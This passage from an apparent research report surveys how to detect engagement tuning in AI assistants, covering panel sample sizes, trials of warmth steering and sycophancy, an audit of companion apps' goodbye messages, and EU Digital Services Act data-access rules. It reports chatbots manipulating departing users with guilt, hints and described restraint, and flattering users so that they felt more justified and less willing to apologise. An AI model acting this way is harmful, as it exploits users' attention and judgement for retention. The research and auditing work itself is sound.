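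The same approach could test features more suspect than speed. If a fault switched off memory or follow-up suggestions for a day, researchers could see whether the affected people came back less often that week, and whether they missed the feature. The researchers would need to know exactly who had lost it, and a fault that also slowed everything down would be useless.

### How many people a panel needs

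Wellbeing varies a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to AI, so small effects need large groups. The number needed in each of two equal groups is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.01} \approx 1{,}570$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and the other values are the same as in the calculation for hook rates. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

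If 24% drop out, as in the study by Hwang and colleagues, the researchers must start with about 4,120 people, or 2,060 in each group. In early 2026, about one in six people who answered the screening questions went on to donate. At that rate, the researchers would have to screen nearly 25,000 people. Payments for one round would total about $29,000 at the $7 per person that Karnam and colleagues paid for a survey and conversations, or $99,000 at the $24 that Zhang and colleagues paid. Prolific's fees and staff time would be extra.

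Measuring the same people before and after a change to the assistant can reduce the number of participants needed. If their wellbeing scores at the two times have a correlation of 0.7, comparing how much the scores changed, rather than the scores themselves, cuts the requirement to about 940 people per group. If the correlation is below 0.5, comparing changes in scores requires more people than comparing the scores themselves.

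A single update would probably change wellbeing by less than 0.1 standard deviations, since even people who left Facebook altogether gained less than that. If the 767 donors of early 2026 had been split into two equal groups and surveyed once, the smallest difference they could reliably have revealed would have been about 0.2 standard deviations. For the 300 people in InVivoGPT, it would have been about 0.32. A panel should therefore measure wellbeing, but behaviour and endorsed value would probably be more informative because they are closer to what an update changes.

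Effects on susceptible users are even harder to detect. If these users make up 2% of all users, a random panel of 3,140 would include about 63 of them, enough to detect only a very large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Researchers could recruit more people who are lonely or already depend on the assistant, but they would be guessing which traits make users susceptible, as they would with scripted tests.

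### What a panel cannot see

A panel measures what happened to people, so it can't show why the provider made a change. If use rises and endorsed value falls after an update, it becomes hard to argue that people use the assistant more simply because it is more helpful. But the company may have chosen that version for its return rate, or may never have looked at the return rate. Launch records could settle this, and investigators could use the panel's results to decide which launch to ask about.

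The exported files that Karnam and colleagues describe include conversations, shared links, ratings and uploads, but not system prompts, notifications or suggested follow-ups. Members would have to install software or send screenshots to record those. An export also wouldn't normally include conversations that the user had deleted.

Panel members may also be in different A/B tests without knowing it. If a provider gives 5% of users a version tuned more strongly toward engagement, a panel of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. Their use might change noticeably while the panel's average barely moved. Researchers could look for a cluster of members whose replies changed on the same day, but only the provider knows who was in which group.

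When a change reaches everyone at once, its effects are hard to assess because there are no unaffected users to compare against. Users of a rival assistant can serve as a comparison group only if their assistant didn't change at about the same time, and the big providers release new versions every few weeks. An event study can still detect a sudden jump in use, but it would probably miss the effects of a slow rise in hooks over two years, because people's habits and their idea of a normal conversation would also shift in that time. Saved replies from older versions would show how the assistant changed, but the panel data couldn't show how its members would have lived without that change.

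## Experiments that compare return visits with wellbeing

An experiment can show how people would have fared with a different assistant, which a panel can't. Researchers randomly give people versions of an assistant that differ in one trait, such as warmth, then measure how often people return to each version and how using it affects their wellbeing.

If a trait brings people back and also benefits them, plain helpfulness could explain why a provider chose it. If it brings them back without benefiting them, a provider that keeps whichever version has the best retention will select it anyway. In the two-selves model described earlier, such a trait raises only moreishness. Researchers looking for one need to show that

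$$\Delta_R > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_B < \delta$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the trait's effect on return visits, $\Delta_B$ is its effect on some measure of benefit, and $\delta$ is the smallest benefit that would justify the extra use.

The condition on benefit is harder to establish because a small trial will miss almost any benefit. The whole confidence interval for $\Delta_B$ therefore has to lie below $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.1 standard deviations, an estimate of 0.02 would be enough if its interval ran from −0.04 to 0.08, but not if it ran from −0.20 to 0.24, because the benefit could then still be larger than $\delta$.

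### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how hard an assistant tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding version is formal and impersonal.

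They set the dose with a steering vector. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of contrasting replies to train a list of numbers, $v$. Adding it to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. At layer 31 of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B, they replaced the activations $h$ with

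$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A system prompt could also have asked for warmth, but users can talk a model out of its prompt. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and steered models by less than 0.25.

The main trial ran for four weeks with 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person was randomly assigned a version with a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. About 400 people received each dose, and 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation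 and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
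| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Kirk and colleagues separate liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the desire to continue it. The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in liking shrank over time. They were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as people came to enjoy the warm versions less and the cold ones more. If the gap closed at a steady rate, it averaged about 10 points in the first week and 5 in the last. A provider that relied on a one-week A/B test would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth by a factor of about two.

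Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But most of that growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant, so it may reflect the coming loss more than steadily deepening attachment. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, especially with the warmer versions, where the decline was faster.

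The wellbeing results are unusually precise. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a gain of 0.06, which people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks, is unlikely. The interval for social health reaches 0.10, so a small benefit is still possible. Warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month.

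The topic of conversation also mattered. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the assistant than those who discussed policy, and 7.5 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship later. Their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. They ended the month about level with people who had had only one conversation, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. That comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the single-conversation study. Memory, a feature an outsider might well suspect, had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant.

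For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of developing dependency and estimate that relationship-seeking versions of the assistant produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed, or about 4 in 100. Among people who had a relationship-seeking version and also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one extra case for every 11. The classification is based only on the direction of each person's trends, not their size, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who came to dislike the assistant but couldn't stop using it.

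Two features of the trial limit what it can show about engagement tuning. First, the team paid participants to come back every weekday, so it could measure sadness and intentions but not voluntary return visits. The closest behavioural measure was a choice at the very end between saying goodbye to the assistant, which took some of the participants' own time, and simply finishing. Overall, 44% said goodbye, but the rate was about the same for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Second, the steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from flattery.

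Most measures of appeal and attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Engagement tuning would be expected to move models towards the peak, but so would training on users' immediate ratings, because people rate warm versions most generously at the start.

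### What keeps people after they say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied a much narrower trait, how a chatbot replies to a user who is leaving. In three sets of chatbot records, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in very long conversations. Software can therefore easily recognise the moment of leaving.

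To audit six companion apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, 200 times per app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- telling users that they are leaving too soon
- hinting at something they will miss
- implying that their departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing them to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

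PolyBuzz used one of these in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across the five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, never used one.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its maker had openly trained its bots for retention. Goodbyes without pressure to stay are therefore poor evidence that a company isn't tuning for engagement. High rates are ambiguous too, because users write the characters on Character.ai, and a possessive boyfriend character that blocks the door may be behaving as its author wrote it.

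The audit couldn't show whether the tactics work, so De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the reply each person received, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read one of these replies, with a blander control message, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

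| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The ratios are large partly because people have no need to answer an ordinary farewell, but have to write back if they want to hear the "one more thing". In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

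Enjoyment doesn't explain the extra messages. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hint expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got an ordinary farewell (about 57 out of 100 in both groups), but their curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher. Because this result compares randomised groups, it is stronger evidence than the statistical models that De Freitas and colleagues used to trace the effects of the other tactics. In those models, anger led people to write short, corrective replies, and guilt had no detectable effect. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a bond with the chatbot.

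A company that selected for messages per session would keep all five tactics. One that selected for retention would probably drop restraint and pleading, which made people want to quit, and keep the hint, which produced the most messages with no measurable drawback. Auditors who look for the most offensive goodbyes may therefore be looking for messages that careful engagement tuning would remove. This inference relies on what participants said they intended to do, since nobody in these experiments had an app to return to the next day.

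Because people don't enjoy the hint more, it is also a better sign of training on continued use than of training on approval.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

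People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing the two voices is fairer than comparing either with text, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. The voices differed by only 36 seconds a day. If a more expressive voice does lead people to use an assistant longer, the effect would be hard to detect in a trial with a daily quota.

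The first version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the chatbot version people were assigned affected how long they used it, so comparing people with equal usage time no longer compares groups made similar by random assignment. In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

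| Result | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People spent longer with voice than with text | Random assignment |
| Voice, text and topic made no detectable difference to the four outcomes | Random assignment |
| People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable | Correlation |
| People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it | Correlation |
| Loneliness fell slightly on average | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |

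News coverage focused on the link between heavy use and loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier. To find out whether extra use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how much time people spend with ChatGPT.

The experiment could also have missed an effect that was small or limited to a few users. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, though adjusting for starting scores makes smaller differences detectable. If 2% of users are susceptible, each of the nine combinations of mode and topic would have included about two of them.

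*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's parallel analysis of its own platform, describes an automated review of nearly 40 million interactions, most of which contained no signs of emotional engagement. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which also surveyed more than 4,000 users, found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. Heavy voice users in this group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. These findings are also correlations, but no outside team could have produced them, and they give researchers a reason to recruit such people deliberately.

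### Flattery and the wish to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on flattery with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version treated whatever they had done as justified, and the other as unjustified.

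In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people who got the flattering version rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Results were similar when people only read a reply to an invented dilemma. The 2026 paper repeats that experiment with some participants believing a human had written the reply, and flattery had much the same effect on their judgement.

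Flattery is the most worrying trait in these trials for anyone who relies on user ratings. An auditor who asked people to rate the advice straight after the conversation would have scored the flattering version as more helpful. Participants described both versions as objective about equally often, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

However, the experiment exaggerates the contrast because it compared the flattering version with a critic rather than a neutral adviser. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critic must have been unfair to some people, and part of the 13% may reflect their irritation at unjust criticism. The flattering version does resemble real products in that it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

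Cheng and colleagues write that flattery drives engagement. After one conversation, they measured whether people intended to return, which is weaker evidence than whether they did. They also measured willingness to apologise, which isn't the same as wellbeing, and some people who refuse to apologise are right. Researchers could survey participants a month later on whether the relationship had recovered and whether they still thought the advice was good.

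### Trials in which chatbots helped

Some trials have found that using a chatbot improves wellbeing. Researchers at Dartmouth trained a chatbot called Therabot on simulated therapy sessions, then enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating and gave 106 of them the chatbot (*Psychiatric News*, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell among its users, who opened it on an average of 24 days of the month.

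Frequent use and benefit can go together. The 24 days aren't a clean measure of how much people wanted to use Therabot, because the researchers prompted them to use it every day. The researchers then left it available for four more weeks without prompts. Visits in that second month are a much better measure of whether people wanted to return, and any trial of an assistant could easily copy this design.

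*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the app that had no manipulative goodbyes in the audit. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people with the app, whose resilience also rose. This shows that a companion app can help people without pressuring them to stay. But the trial compared having Flourish with not having it, so it can't show whether a version that pressured users to stay would have helped less.

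### Problems with the measures

These trials most often measure loneliness, which is a poor way to tell engagement tuning from plain helpfulness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Like earlier experiments on leaving social media, this one tested a whole product. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group, and the fourteen-day group met more people in person. General wellbeing didn't change.

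Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. An assistant that gives good recipes removes a reason to call a relative, so its users could become lonelier even if the provider had tuned it only for good answers. A rise in loneliness after an update might therefore mean that the assistant was pressing users harder to stay, or that it had become more useful.

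The estimate is fragile because Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. However, a difference of 0.16 remained in a follow-up with 442 people two weeks later.

Scales of dependence have other problems. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average score for emotional dependence began at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a harmful version of the assistant could raise it but a better one could hardly lower it. Some items also measure usefulness. The reliance scale used by Kirk and colleagues combines wishing to talk to the assistant between sessions with having acted on its advice, which people also do when the advice is good. Dependence is also closer to a measure of how strongly an assistant draws people back than of how much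 it benefits them, so researchers who use it to measure both would be measuring the same thing twice.

Measures of life satisfaction and general wellbeing avoid these problems, but their scores rarely change. Zhao and colleagues note that other studies lasting a few weeks also found little change.

Regret would be more informative. A hook that holds someone for ninety seconds won't affect their life satisfaction, but they may well remember it with annoyance, or not remember it at all. None of these experiments made regret a main outcome, but panels could measure it through the suggested review of randomly picked past conversations.

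Four weeks is also short. Habits may take longer to form, and in Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. But longer studies lose people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of Character.AI users, kept only 37% of its participants for a year.

### From a laboratory version to a shipped product

In the laboratory, researchers choose the schedule, often the topic and sometimes the words the user signs off with. Participants can't switch to a rival assistant, and they get no notifications the next morning. The steered Llama was also far smaller than the models behind the main assistants. A trait that attracts users only slightly under these conditions might attract them more in a phone app, or less if they just want a spreadsheet fixed.

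Even a perfect trial would establish only that a trait can make people return to an assistant more often without a matching benefit to their wellbeing. If auditors later find that trait in a shipped assistant, they have a reason to doubt that helpfulness alone explains it, but they still can't tell whether it came from deliberate tuning or unintended drift.

The trial makes the shipped assistant's behaviour easier to interpret. Before Kirk and colleagues' results, a provider could reasonably assume that people who preferred a warmer assistant in a quick comparison would keep preferring it just as strongly, but it now has reason to check that assumption.

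### Randomising real products and settings

The most convincing design would extend the earlier idea of paying people to change a setting in an assistant they already use. For example, researchers could randomly assign each participant's assistant a friendly or a professional personality. They would pay participants to keep the setting and answer surveys, but not to use the assistant, so that every visit remained voluntary.

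Researchers should measure usage from records rather than rely on participants' memory. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had gone without AI for a fortnight said they were using it much less than the other group, but ChatGPT's usage data showed no clear difference. Zhao and colleagues also built a browser extension that checks an account's recent conversations, including those from a phone. A similar tool could confirm visits throughout a trial.

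Researchers would need about 1,530 people per setting to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who open the assistant on a given day. If a fifth of the friendly group switched back to the professional setting, the expected difference would shrink to 4 points, and researchers would need about 2,400 per setting. The analysis should still count everyone in the group they started in, as in the comparison of users with and without ads.

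After about twelve weeks, the payments would stop and everyone would have to choose a setting, so that nobody kept their old one out of inertia. The researchers would keep recording visits for another month and ask people to judge a few randomly selected past conversations. If the friendly group came back more often but valued those conversations no more, and many of its members switched to the professional setting, it would be hard to argue that friendliness had simply made the assistant more useful.

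An experiment that varies a setting can test only what the provider lets users change, and the assistant's habits from training remain in both groups. Researchers could test the effects of those habits too by randomising people between whole products. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and a version that blocked all but one service could limit each person to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their computer. Researchers would learn which product draws people back more than its benefits explain, but not which of the hundreds of differences between products is responsible. They could then test the most likely causes by changing settings or editing replies in the browser.

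A provider that made the friendly personality its default before the trial may have believed it was good for users. If the provider keeps that default after such a result is published and offers no contrary evidence, ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation.

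## Legal access to provider data, including Article 40

A provider's own records might show why it chose a friendly default, which no trial can do. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for such records from the largest online services under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT will be one of those services from January 2027.

### Who can ask for what

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators get the widest access. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the provider has its EU base, can demand any data they need to check whether the provider is obeying the Act. They can also make the provider explain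 how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to non-public data, under conditions listed in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, or what the provider is doing about one, and publish their results free of charge. The Act counts serious harm to people's mental wellbeing as a systemic risk, which is the natural basis for a request about engagement tuning. Universities anywhere in the world can apply, but most newsrooms can't, because research isn't their main purpose.

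Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, ask the provider directly for data that anyone can already see in the service. This is useful for studying public posts but less so for studying an assistant, whose replies are mostly private. It might help with scripted tests, which providers' terms may forbid. Researchers could argue that a reply anyone can get by typing a question is publicly accessible, though this is untested.

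### How a request reaches the provider

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which supplements the Act with detailed rules, made Article 40(4) usable when it took effect on 29 October 2025. If a team in Amsterdam wanted data from OpenAI, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin. The team could apply to it through an online portal, or apply to the Dutch coordinator, which would give an opinion and forward the application.

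Coimisiún na Meán then has 80 working days to send OpenAI a "reasoned request" or tell the team why it won't. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The request sets out when and how OpenAI must give access. The researchers might receive a copy of the data or have to analyse it on a secure system they can log into but not copy from.

OpenAI would have 15 days to ask for changes, and could do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It would also have to suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator would have another 15 days to decide. If OpenAI still disagreed, it could propose mediation and pay for it, but the coordinator could decline to take part.

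Van de Kerkhof (2025) calculates in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that the process could take up to 150 working days. That count excludes up to 25 working days for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator. If the Amsterdam team applied in the first week of January 2027 and OpenAI used every step, the data might not arrive until about the end of August. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, a provider that thinks the researchers are entitled to no data may also have to go through Ireland's appeal process.

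The delegated regulation also makes each provider publish a catalogue of the data it holds. Researchers can ask for data that isn't in the catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists. Once they have access, the provider must supply the documentation they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It can't restrict their choice of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request provides for it.

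The regulation's recitals, or introductory notes, are its most useful part for detecting engagement tuning. They list examples of data that researchers can request, including people's engagement histories and the results of A/B tests of new features. Recitals guide how authorities interpret a law but don't create duties themselves. Even so, a provider would struggle to argue that Article 40 doesn't cover A/B results.

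### Experience so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data and some concerning AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained any data nearly seven months after the system opened. One cause of delay may be the concentration of work in Dublin. The Irish authority, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

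In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give a detailed account of being refused TikTok data, which they wanted for a study of paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025 and were refused on 19 February 2026 because their application failed five of seven criteria. For example, they hadn't sufficiently justified the data and the time periods they wanted, or shown that they would keep the data secure. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

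Goanta and Iamnitchi took part in a pilot of the system but still misjudged it. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal filing by the whole university and to involve its lawyers and security staff from the start. This will be hard for small groups that want to study assistants and for teams spread across several universities.

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin nonprofit that had stopped collecting Instagram posts in 2021, applied in the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI Overview, the generated summary above the links. The group explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that in February 2024 it had already filed a request about chatbots and the European elections, then waited 20 months for the rules to take effect. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA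 Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, but the group's own account describes only the application.

The request is a useful precedent because a similar question arises about assistants. A summary that keeps people on Google may or may not save them time, and Google has the click records that would help determine which.

Enforcement has gone further on public data than on non-public data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One reason was researchers' lack of access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments to improve access, and in October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

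Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data, without quotas, until the end of June, so it could study risks around the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) calls the ruling consequential. But the ruling concerned public data under Article 40(12), and a court may be less willing to order a company to hand over unpublished experiments.

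### Whether the Act covers ChatGPT's conversations

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental wellbeing, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. But people often talk to ChatGPT without triggering a web search, and lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers those conversations.

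On the narrow reading, they mostly aren't. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that asking ChatGPT who is standing in a local election should fall under the Act, while discussing whom to vote for may not. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata had raised a similar objection in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, arguing that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. The 159.1 million figure also supports this reading because it counts only people who used search.

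The broad reading relies on the wording of the risk assessment duty, which covers the service "and its related systems", including algorithmic ones. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is such a system, and add that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions when it designated the service. The Commission has described ChatGPT as a hybrid, much as *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had proposed, and Pinsent Masons quotes the legal definition of a search engine, which allows results "in any format". However, Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, which OpenAI could cite for the narrow reading.

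The narrow reading is awkward to apply. ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search, so the Act might cover a conversation about insomnia at the fourth message but not at the fifth. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often. But the EU could have written a law about chatbots and didn't, and a court may be reluctant to treat every private conversation as part of a search engine.

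A researcher can avoid some of this dispute by asking about what search and chat share. If the same model writes both search and chat replies, its reward signals and launch tests affect search users whichever reading is right. A request for data on how lonely people use ChatGPT for company would probably fail on the narrow reading.

OpenAI could also challenge the designation itself. Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs, lost in the EU's General Court, and have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

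### Other assistants

Whether Article 40 covers an assistant depends partly on where people use it.

| Service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Designated, with duties applying by January 2027 |
| ChatGPT without search | Disputed |
| Google's AI Overviews | Covered as part of Google Search |
| Gemini app | Not designated separately |
| Grok on X | Covered as a feature of X, at least for risks it creates there |
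| Meta's AI characters on Instagram | Probably covered as a feature of Instagram |
| Claude, Character.AI and Replika | Not designated |

MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* reports that Google filed a risk assessment for AI Overviews before releasing them in Europe. Google has therefore accepted that the feature falls under the Act. The Act also fairly clearly covers Grok, because the Commission is investigating X over sexual images that Grok may have generated without people's consent. Nobody has yet tested whether the Act covers Meta's characters.

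Those characters might nevertheless be a better subject for a first request than ChatGPT. Instagram's duties already apply, and Meta has reported in a published paper that it optimised the characters for engagement. Before OpenAI's duties begin, researchers could ask for the A/B test results behind the paper's figures and any wellbeing measures that Meta left out.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk in its 2026 risk assessment. Under the delegated regulation, a provider's data catalogue should include data related to the risks the provider has identified. Google should therefore list whatever data it has about such relationships, and an applicant could quote the assessment to show that the risk is real.

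### A model request

A request to OpenAI about engagement tuning might contain five items.

| Data requested | Link to mental wellbeing | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A/B results for all candidate models, system prompts and features, with every metric considered at launch and including rejected versions | Whether versions that raised use also raised signs of distress or compulsive use | Whether engagement won when it conflicted with quality, which separates tuning from plain helpfulness |
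| Launch criteria, with a record of exceptions | Whether a wellbeing problem could stop a launch | Whether the company selected for use, which separates tuning from drift |
| The reward signals used in training, their relative weights and the dates of changes | Whether training rewards replies that keep distressed people talking | Whether the rewards target continued use, which suggests tuning, or only approval, which suggests drift |
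| Retention and hours of use by user group, including the heaviest users | Whether extra use falls on people at risk | Whether hooks work mainly on susceptible users, which would be unlikely under plain helpfulness |
| Every internal measure of wellbeing, dependence or regret, including abandoned ones | Direct evidence of benefit or harm | Whether use rose while endorsed value fell, and whether the company knew |

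The refusal Goanta and Iamnitchi received shows that the team needs to justify the dates it requests. A period from January 2025 to January 2027 would include the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the arrival of ads in 31 European countries in August 2026. Because Article 40 concerns risks in the EU, the team should ask for test results from EU users, and for results from elsewhere if OpenAI relied on them when releasing a version in Europe.

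Rejected versions are essential. If researchers saw only the versions that OpenAI released, they might find that nearly all of them raised retention, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had chosen them for that reason or whether better models simply tend to bring people back. With the rejected versions as well, they could estimate

$$P(\text{launch}_j) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_E E_j + \beta_Q Q_j + \beta_W W_j\big)$$

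where $E_j$, $Q_j$ and $W_j$ are version $j$'s effects on engagement, answer quality and wellbeing, and $\sigma$ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Each $\beta$ measures how strongly that effect influenced the decision. If OpenAI cared about retention only as a sign of quality, $\beta_E$ should be close to zero once the model accounts for quality and wellbeing.

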